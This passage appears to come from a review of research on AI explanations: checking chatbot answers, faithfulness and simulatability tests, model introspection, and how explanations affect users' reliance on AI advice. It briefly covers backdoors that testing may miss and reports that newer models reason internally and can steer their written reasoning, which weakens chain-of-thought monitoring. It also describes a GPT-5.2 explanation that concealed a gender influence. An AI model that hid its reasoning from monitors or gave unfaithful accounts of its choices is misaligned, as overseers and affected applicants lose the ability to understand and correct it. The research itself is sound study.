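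Checking aids depend on users having something to check answers against, and current chatbots often don't provide it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a claim or recommendation that the user could check. The chatbots referred to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of their answers, but included a web address in only 1.33%. In 28.7% of exchanges, the user's next message questioned or disputed the answer.

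The true rate of checking could be higher, because the records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. But some of the recorded checks were questions like "Are you sure?", which rely on the system that made the claim. The New York lawyers made this mistake when they asked ChatGPT about the case it had invented. Users do seem to want a better way to check, since participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) wanted to see sources as well as explanations.

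### What checking one answer can miss

A true answer can come from an unfair process. Suppose a bank's LLM recommends refusing a loan applicant because of an eight-month gap in employment, and the loan officer confirms the gap. The LLM may still overlook the same gap when the applicant's name suggests a different ethnic background, and checking this one application would not reveal that. If the LLM refused 30% of one group and 35% of another with equivalent applications, the bank would need about 1,400 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

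Some influences are hard to find even with thousands of tests. Orgad and colleagues ask whether testing a model without looking inside it could ever rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion sequences. They raise the same doubt about deception and cite researchers who looked inside models to find out when clinical predictions relied too much on a patient's demographic details.

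Checking answers can also miss problems that will cause failures later. Someone who checked the labels from Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier would have found few mistakes, and would have needed an explanation to see that the classifier relied on irrelevant words.

Supporters of checking have several replies. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions, and agree that explanations of a model's process may be useful for debugging and audits. Auditors can also find many biases without inspecting the model's internals, by using prompt counterfactuals, such as changing a name or masking a phrase, across a large sample. Inspection also isn't yet a dependable alternative. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still largely can't verify the absence of dangerous mechanisms, even in models whose weights are public. These replies are convincing for common biases, but checking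 offers little protection against a rare trigger that nobody thinks to test.

### Which aim suits which purpose

Orgad and colleagues recommend that researchers state who will use an explanation and for what. They say end users need reasons in plain language and ways to steer the system, auditors need summaries of how it behaves overall, and developers need details that help them fix it. The table applies this approach to four purposes.

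| Purpose | Help with checking the answer | Explanation of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Using an answer | Usually the main need: sources, sub-questions, opposing arguments and known weak spots | Seldom necessary for one decision, but useful to people who rely on the same model often |
| Contesting a decision | Finds false or outdated facts | Shows which facts affected the decision, and must be faithful |
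| Auditing a system | Measures how often a sample of answers is right | Finds differences between groups and, with access to the network, possibly hidden triggers |
| Debugging a model | Finds failures to investigate | Helps to locate the cause in the prompt, the training data or the network |

People who contest a decision often need both to check the facts it cites and to find out whether those facts affected it. Suppose the applicant who was refused over an eight-month employment gap had been out of work for only three months. Checking the letter against her employment records would reveal the error, and masking the mention of the gap over many runs would show whether it had made refusal more likely. If it hadn't, correcting the record probably wouldn't change the recommendation. If the gap really was eight months and did count against her, she could still argue that the bank should not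 have considered it.

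## Whether a model's account of itself matches its behaviour

To test whether the reasons in an explanation affected a classifier's prediction, researchers usually delete the words the explanation cites and check whether the prediction changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this test doesn't suit LLMs' explanations of themselves. The test relies on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and none of them holds for LLMs.

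### Why deletion tests mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg's "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a single LLM can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning changed. Testers therefore need to run each version many times, as with prompt counterfactuals.

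The "prediction assumption" is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. Inputs that look alike to a person may not be similar for an LLM. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower a model's accuracy, although the sentence adds no information. Deleting words from a prompt can also leave unnatural text, which some models refuse to answer. A tester can allow for this by also deleting irrelevant phrases of the same length and recording how often the answer changes.

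The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. But an LLM can fill gaps in the input with what it learned in training. Suppose a loan applicant writes that she is a surgeon with a high income, and the LLM cites her income as its reason for approving the loan. Deleting the mention of income may not change the decision, because the LLM associates surgeons with high pay. A deletion test would then count the explanation as unfaithful, although the approval may well have depended on her income. Repeated runs and control deletions don't solve this problem.

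Another common test is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as the pattern of (A) answers in the experiment by Turpin and others, and check whether the model mentions it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that the test works only when the hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

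### Testing explanations by prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* shares two authors with the study that found LLMs' self-written counterfactuals unreliable, but it reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

1. An LLM reads a patient's record, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
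2. The researchers choose another patient from the same dataset whose record differs in no more than two facts.
3. A predictor model sees the first record, the LLM's answer and the second record, and predicts the LLM's answer for the second patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
4. The LLM answers for the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

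Both records are complete and come from real data, so the test avoids the gaps that deletion leaves. The cases also have to be similar, or the predictor would need facts that the explanation doesn't contain. The researchers borrow an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. An observer can't tell from this explanation whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

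The resulting score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{without}}$ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation, and $A_{\text{with}}$ is the share with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the improvement is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative score means that they lowered accuracy. The same 0.09 improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 would score 0.90. When there is so little room for improvement, a few lucky predictions can change the score a lot.

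The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Five models, most of them fairly small, made the predictions, and some of these were also among the 18.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. Averaged over the models, NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

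These results are compatible with the earlier finding about counterfactuals. If an LLM says that a patient's age strongly influenced its answer, the statement can help someone predict its answer for a much younger patient, even if the LLM can't say at what age its answer would change.

Part of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from randomness in the models' answers. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 93% of the time. An observer who always predicted that answer would be right 93% of the time. If accuracy without explanations were 70%, the highest possible NSG would then be 0.23 / 0.30, or about 77%. The researchers estimated this ceiling for two models by running them repeatedly. Qwen3-32B scored 36% with a ceiling of 78%, and Gemma 3 27B scored 35% with a ceiling of 91%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall.

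### Explanations that mislead every reader

Explanations can help on average even when some of them are very bad. The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 13% to 15% of cases for the smallest models and about 6% to 9% for the leading ones.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited the equal numbers and a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the same principle would have meant killing the four women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

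The researchers looked for a wider pattern of this kind and mostly didn't find one. In the income task, explanations were more often highly misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have been worse at describing how they used complicated, relevant facts than at reporting that they used sensitive ones. However, an average score can't rule out exceptions, which still matter to the people they affect.

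### Explanations borrowed from another model

Explanations might help predictors without containing anything specific to the model. A competent account of why a patient probably has heart disease could improve predictions no matter who wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family, and predictors from outside both families.

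| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations from models that had played no part in producing the answers provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was available from any good model.

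The models' own explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which was too consistent across model families to be chance. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Most of the models reason in writing before they answer, and that text could have given them the advantage, but the Gemma models don't do this and had an advantage too.

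A simpler possibility is that the advantage comes from the model's general habits. A model that gives a lot of weight to chest pain when it makes a diagnosis will probably also mention chest pain when it explains one, even if it uses nothing from the earlier computation. The researchers could test this by giving a fresh copy of the model the record and the answer, and asking it to explain the answer as if another model had written it. If those explanations worked just as well, the advantage would not come from access to what happened in that case.

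All the main tests also used either yes-or-no questions about records from tables or dilemmas with two options. These tasks are closer to what the loan classifier does than to what a chatbot usually does, and the researchers describe free-text generation as an open problem.

### Testing explanations on real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviour in real chatbot conversations rather than in tables. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. An AI investigator then renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 runs. The original names had apparently misled it.

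The method avoids two of the problems with deletion tests by running each version many times and filtering out cases in which a trivial rewording changes the output for no apparent reason. It counts an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the rate moves by 15 points or less. As a result, it leaves out behaviour with many small causes.

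The researchers trained models on explanations from these investigations, then checked whether the models' new explanations helped other LLMs predict the effects of edits. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong predictor can already work out a lot from the conversation, so an explanation has less room to improve its accuracy and more room to reduce it. The size of a simulatability gain therefore depends partly on the predictor. This is a reason for caution about the NSG results, because none of the five predictors was among the strongest models available.

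### What happens when people make the predictions

The most important readers of a model's explanations are people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 volunteers with yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. They then made another prediction, this time with GPT-4's explanation as well.

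The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. By the formula above, the NSG is about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, though some of that increase may have come from considering the question a second time.

The results varied with the type of follow-up question. Three LLMs wrote some of the questions, and the researchers produced the rest by making specific changes to the originals.

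| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption in the original | 36% | 40% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces the key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

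With only 100 predictions in each row, the differences between the gains mean little. The differences in difficulty are much larger. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than chance, with or without the explanation. When it changed only a word like "all", most people were right before they saw an explanation, so the explanation could improve little. A researcher could make explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

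The volunteers' notes suggest why the explanations sometimes helped. People did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up. For instance, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition the explanation didn't discuss, people remained unsure. Other explanations led people to wrong predictions. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

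Hong and Roth also gave the task to two LLM judges. Explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The judges could decline to make a prediction, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. The best type of question also depended on the judge. Questions that replaced the key term usually produced the largest gains for the weaker judge, while questions that changed words like "all" worked well for the stronger one.

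On the questions that volunteers answered, the LLM judge matched their predictions only about 60% of the time. The larger NSG study shows that self-explanations contain information that helps predict a model's behaviour, but this disagreement suggests that people may not be able to extract it.

### Whether models can learn to describe their own workings

The small advantage of a model's own explanations over those borrowed from another model matters in practice. If models have no privileged access to their own workings, a bank could use any capable LLM to explain its recommendations, and questioning the model that made them would add nothing to a study of its behaviour.

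Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, report some of the strongest evidence for privileged access. They used established research tools to work out facts about a model's internals, then trained models to state those facts in words. The training covered three tasks:

- **Describing features.** A feature is a direction in the network's internal numbers that responds to a particular kind of content. If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
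- **Predicting the effect of an internal change.** While the model reads "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace part of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model has to say whether the output changes, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a deletion.** The trained model has to say whether the answer to a question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B".

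On all three tasks, models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. The table shows results for the first task, in which Llama 3.1 8B was the model being explained. The middle column scores how well each description matched a reference description. The last column shows how well descriptions of complete internal states predicted where those states would be active. A perfect score in either column is 100.

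| Model or method that writes the description | Single features | Complete internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

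Llama 3.1 8B described itself better than Qwen3 8B or the much larger Llama 3.1 70B described it. But two closely related models did equally well on its single features and almost as well on its complete states. Li and colleagues found that a model performed better the more similar it was to the model it described. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes a similar result from an earlier study, where model similarity explained most of the apparent advantage models had in reporting their own judgements of language.

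Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture. Each model encodes information in its own way, and Li and colleagues inserted the numbers to be explained directly into the model that was explaining them. A model's own numbers are already in a form familiar to it, while a different model must first learn to translate them.

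The results for the 70B model support this argument. When Li and colleagues first trained a translation between the two models' internal numbers (the "alignment" in the table), the 70B model's score on single features rose from 63.9 to 74.1, which closed most of the gap. A large gap remained for complete states, perhaps because the translation was imperfect. The argument also applies less directly to the deletion task, because the question is ordinary text and no internal numbers need translating. A similar model might still do well there simply because it would give similar answers.

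An advantage that comes from architecture is still useful to a developer, since the model itself or a closely related one is a good starting point for building a tool that describes the model's internals. The results mean less for a user, because the models needed tens of thousands of training examples and two of the three tasks involved internal numbers that nobody supplies in a normal chat. The experiments show that models can learn to describe parts of their own workings, but not that an ordinary chatbot does so when a loan applicant asks for reasons.

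### Guessing a setting outside the network

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. If the network gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the program draws that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With two possible tokens that score 2 and 0, the program picks the first one 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 73% of the time at a temperature of 2.

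Comşa and Shanahan had earlier treated a model's correct report of its sampling temperature, based on a sentence it had just written, as a simple form of introspection. Song and colleagues object that this definition is too loose. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can say whether they have a fever, but anyone else could learn this in the same way. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

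Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences and each other's. They did no better than chance, and had no advantage in judging their own temperature.

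This is good evidence that the models were inferring an answer from the style of the text. It is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because temperature isn't part of the network. The program that runs the model applies it after the network has produced its scores, so the resulting words may be the network's only information about it. A loan applicant's income does enter the network's computation, and a model could have access to how it used the income even if it can't detect its temperature.

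### Predicting behaviour and detecting interference

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models generally predicted their own output better than other models did. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The models had to predict, without reasoning in writing, things such as a particular word in their next reply or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. The researchers hadn't trained them for the task.

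Predicting an answer is different from explaining it. A model might predict the fifth word of its reply by starting to compute the reply internally. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out that this counts as privileged access, because an outsider who sees only the prompt can't do it, but that it doesn't require the model to represent anything about how it reaches its answers.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. This is closer to what a loan applicant wants to know. Training improved the predictions a lot, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The experiment gives no sign of privileged access in these two models, though it doesn't rule it out in larger ones.

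Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal states, and the model had learned from examples to predict a new sentence's group. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the input words did equally well. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always naming the larger group.

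The other kind of experiment, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran, plants a concept in a model's internal states and tests whether the model notices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a condition in which they left the internal states alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected some of the planted concepts, often reported interference in this condition too. The models couldn't reliably tell the two conditions apart, even when the researchers offered "a change to the prompt" as a possible answer. They may have detected only that something was unusual, without any specific information about their internal states.

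Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that to introspect, a model must represent its internal states as its own, not just use them. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number gets too large. The rule could be very reliable, but they wouldn't call it introspection. A loan applicant has less reason to care about this distinction. If an LLM's reports about what influenced its recommendation were as reliable as that rule, she could use them whether or not the LLM was introspecting.

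Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review this research and conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports alone can rarely settle whether a model has such access, and proposes checking whether the model's decision and its report share the same internal computation. This check would address the gap in the NSG study, where a model's general habits could produce the same advantage as real access to its earlier reasoning.

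### Visible reasoning in late 2026

A model's answer depends most on its chain of thought when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. If it can solve the problem without them, the written steps may leave out whatever determined the answer.

Newer models can do much more without writing out their working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with mathematics problems. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes.

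The institute is interested in this because developers often use one AI system to supervise another by reading its reasoning and checking its actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such supervision possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some have weakened faster than they expected.

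OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over the content of its written reasoning. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable.

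A recommendation on a loan application probably requires far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a current model may not need to write out any reasoning first. If it does, the bank should test that reasoning as it would any other self-explanation, by checking whether it helps people predict what the model does with similar applications. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that reasoning traces helped predictor models, much as ordinary explanations did. But Karvonen and colleagues found that reasoning models had many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict, even with the full chain of thought visible.

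## Whether explanations in conversation improve users' decisions

Even if a bank knew that its LLM explained its recommendations faithfully, it might not know whether the explanations helped loan officers make better decisions. The explanations might convince an officer to accept bad recommendations along with good ones. Researchers test for this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond. Most experiments on conversational explanations study classifiers, while most experiments on LLMs' own answers use fixed text rather than conversation.

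### Measuring appropriate reliance

One way to test whether people rely on an AI's advice well is to have them decide alone, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. This is better than counting how often they follow the advice, because the count ignores whether the advice was right. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications this way. In 20 of them, the officer's first choice is wrong and the AI is right, and the officer switches in 15. In another 10, the officer's first choice is right and the AI is wrong, and the officer keeps the first choice in 4.

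Researchers summarise this behaviour with two rates, relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first choice and right advice}} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first choices kept}}{\text{cases with a right first choice and wrong advice}} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.40$$

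An officer who accepted all advice would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so a low RSR indicates over-reliance. An officer who ignored all advice would have a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

For a yes-or-no decision, the two rates determine how much the advice changes accuracy:

$$\Delta = w \times \text{RAIR} - r \times (1 - \text{RSR})$$

Here $w$ is the share of all cases in which the first choice is wrong and the advice is right, and $r$ is the share in which the first choice is right and the advice is wrong. This officer's accuracy rose by 0.20 × 0.75 − 0.10 × 0.60, or 9 percentage points, even though the officer followed most of the wrong advice that contradicted a right first choice. When an AI is usually better than its user, a rise in accuracy can therefore hide a lot of over-reliance.

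### Loan decisions with a dashboard, a chat or neither

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each person judged ten applications from 11 facts, such as income and credit history, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups:

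- The control group saw the advice without any explanation.
- The dashboard group could also open five explanation tools, which included SHAP, a counterfactual method and a tool for trying out changes to the application.
- The button chat group reached the same tools by choosing questions from a menu in a chat window.
- The comparison chat group used a version that also compared the tools' results with the three facts each person had named as most important.
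- The LLM agent group typed questions to a system based on GPT-4, which ran the tools and put their results into words.

| Group | Correct final decisions | RAIR | RSR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 minutes |
| Button chat | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 minutes |
| Comparison chat | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 minutes |
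| LLM agent | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 minutes |

All four groups with explanations had a significantly lower RSR than the control group, and the LLM agent group's RSR was also significantly lower than the dashboard group's. Only the button chat group had a significantly higher RAIR than the control group. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by always following the AI.

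We can use average accuracy and agreement to calculate how often people accepted right and wrong advice, because in a yes-or-no decision a person is right by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Final decisions matched the AI's advice 74% of the time in the control group and 89% in the LLM agent group. Since the AI was right 70% of the time, the control group must have accepted about 76% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. The LLM agent group accepted about 87% of right advice and 93% of wrong advice. Talking to the agent made people more willing to accept advice, and the increase was larger when the advice was wrong.

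The RSR figures are less precise than they look. If the AI was wrong on three of the ten applications, each person had at most three chances to keep a right first choice, and fewer if their own first choice was also wrong. Scores within each group therefore varied widely. The researchers added the LLM agent as a follow-up comparison that they had not preregistered, so its results need replication more than the others do.

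The comparison chat showed people how their reasons differed from the AI's, which is similar to the devil's advocate approach that Suh and colleagues proposed. It did not produce significantly better reliance than the ordinary button chat. This is only a partial test of their proposal, because the chat never presented arguments that the AI might be wrong.

### Whether people understood the classifier better

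He et al. predicted that people would report better understanding with the button chat or the comparison chat than with the dashboard, but they found no significant difference in the planned test. The paper's abstract still states that the conversational interface can bring about "a better understanding of the AI system" than the dashboard. The "slightly better" understanding mentioned in the conclusion refers to small differences that could be due to chance.

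They also compared the three facts each person named as most important with SHAP's ranking of the same facts. The LLM agent group's choices matched SHAP's ranking significantly less well than those of any other group that received explanations. This measure is imperfect, because someone with good reasons to disagree with the classifier would also get a low score. But people in the LLM agent group mostly accepted the classifier's decisions while giving different reasons for them.

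The abstract's wording has already influenced later work. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment and two others as early evidence that conversation improves objective understanding.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it in detail, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. He et al. suggest that this illusion caused the over-reliance in their experiment. On this account, people who had explored several tools felt they understood the classifier, so they trusted it even when it was wrong. Fluent replies from an LLM would strengthen that feeling. In an exploratory analysis, people who rated their own understanding, the usefulness of the explanations and their trust higher also tended to over-rely more.

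He and colleagues inferred the illusion from this pattern rather than measuring it directly. To test for it, people could rate their understanding, predict the classifier's decisions on new applications, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop in the ratings would show that they had overestimated what they knew.

Other causes could produce the same results. The LLM agent group spent nearly three times as long on the experiment as the control group, and tired people may defer to advice. Two of the five tools, SHAP and the classifier's decision path, explain why the classifier made its current decision, so a user can easily see more reasons for the advice than against it. GPT-4 may also have misreported some of the tools' results, as an LLM did with SHAP charts in the study by Feustel and colleagues.

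In a smaller experiment, confidence and accuracy did not change together. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed 27 master's students visual patterns and asked them to work out the missing panel. The students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

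| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer increased accuracy but not confidence, and the explanation increased only confidence. As in Hong and Roth's experiment, some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the question again.

### Chat compared with fixed answers

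A useful explanation should help people notice when a model is wrong. Kruschel and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They deliberately trained it on too little data, so it learned implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. Forty-two people then tried to make better predictions than the model.

All participants saw the model's predictions and charts of how each feature, such as temperature or time of day, affected those predictions. One group could also ask an LLM assistant about the charts, while the other had a fixed set of questions and answers. During 16 practice cases, participants learned how far off they and the model had been. They then predicted new cases without feedback or assistance, so the results measured what they had learned.

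| | LLM assistant | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Regions of large model error identified | 34% | 31% |

Both groups beat the model, whose average error was 120.6, but no difference between the groups was significant. The researchers consider the results preliminary, though they expect that a much larger sample would not change them substantially because the observed differences are so small. Their data are still compatible with a larger difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in prediction error runs from about 10 rentals in the assistant's favour to about 15 against it. An advantage of 10 would be nearly half of what people gained over the model.

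The experiment also can't show that explanations helped anyone beat the model, because every group received them. People already know that strong wind discourages cycling, and feedback after each practice case may have taught them whatever else they needed. This model was also easier to beat than a normal one, because the researchers chose half of the practice cases from those it predicted poorly and used comparable cases in the test.

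### Chat compared with reading alone

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear benefit from EMCEE, a system that answers free-form questions about explanations of image classifiers. The researchers built it from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles text and images. In each of five rounds, the model wrote 2,000 practice conversations, a filter removed replies that seemed false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest.

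Sixty people without a background in explainable AI took part. Each saw explanations of three classifiers' decisions about five images and tried to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers had made identical decisions about these images, so participants could only use the explanations to tell them apart. A third of the participants then discussed an explanation with EMCEE, a third discussed it with the original LLaVA-1.5, and the rest studied it alone for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test. The table shows results averaged over the four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP.

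| Group | Right classifier chosen, before | Right classifier chosen, after | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7), before | Self-rated understanding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied alone | 45% | 47% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | 3.9 | 5.2 |

In this study, a feeling of understanding went together with better choices. Only five people used each combination of explanation method and chat system, so comparisons between methods are unreliable. But EMCEE's overall advantage was significant.

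Two features of the test favoured explanations. First, the researchers had picked images for which the more accurate classifiers gave more sensible explanations, and they acknowledge that explanations don't always contain such useful information. Trusting sensible-looking explanations would therefore work well in this test but could lead to bad decisions elsewhere. Second, the test contained no AI recommendation that people might wrongly accept, so it couldn't detect over-reliance. People's trust in the explanations did rise after they talked to EMCEE, although three annotators judged about one in six of its sampled answers to be factually wrong.

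People asked 358 questions in the conversations. Of these, 168 were about the explanation on the screen, such as what the colours in a SHAP image meant, and 87 were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is. The group that studied alone also lacked this knowledge but had nobody to ask.

### Correcting conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. *Explanation Navigator* describes interviews with nine people who looked at explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was an ICE chart, which shows how an applicant's score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same. All nine treated the shape of the curves as evidence of which facts most affected the current score, which the chart doesn't show. Some also took a negative SHAP weight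 to mean that the applicant should increase that value.

The researchers call these explanations "leaky" because people need to know hidden details of the method to judge what they can conclude. In the interviews, showing people three kinds of explanation side by side often failed to prevent misreadings, because they tended to pick a favourite and interpret the others to fit it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people that they had misread the first one.

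The researchers' own system therefore does more than choose an explanation:

1. It works out what the user is trying to learn.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that question, using a prepared description of each method's limits.
3. If not, it tells the user why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can answer the question.

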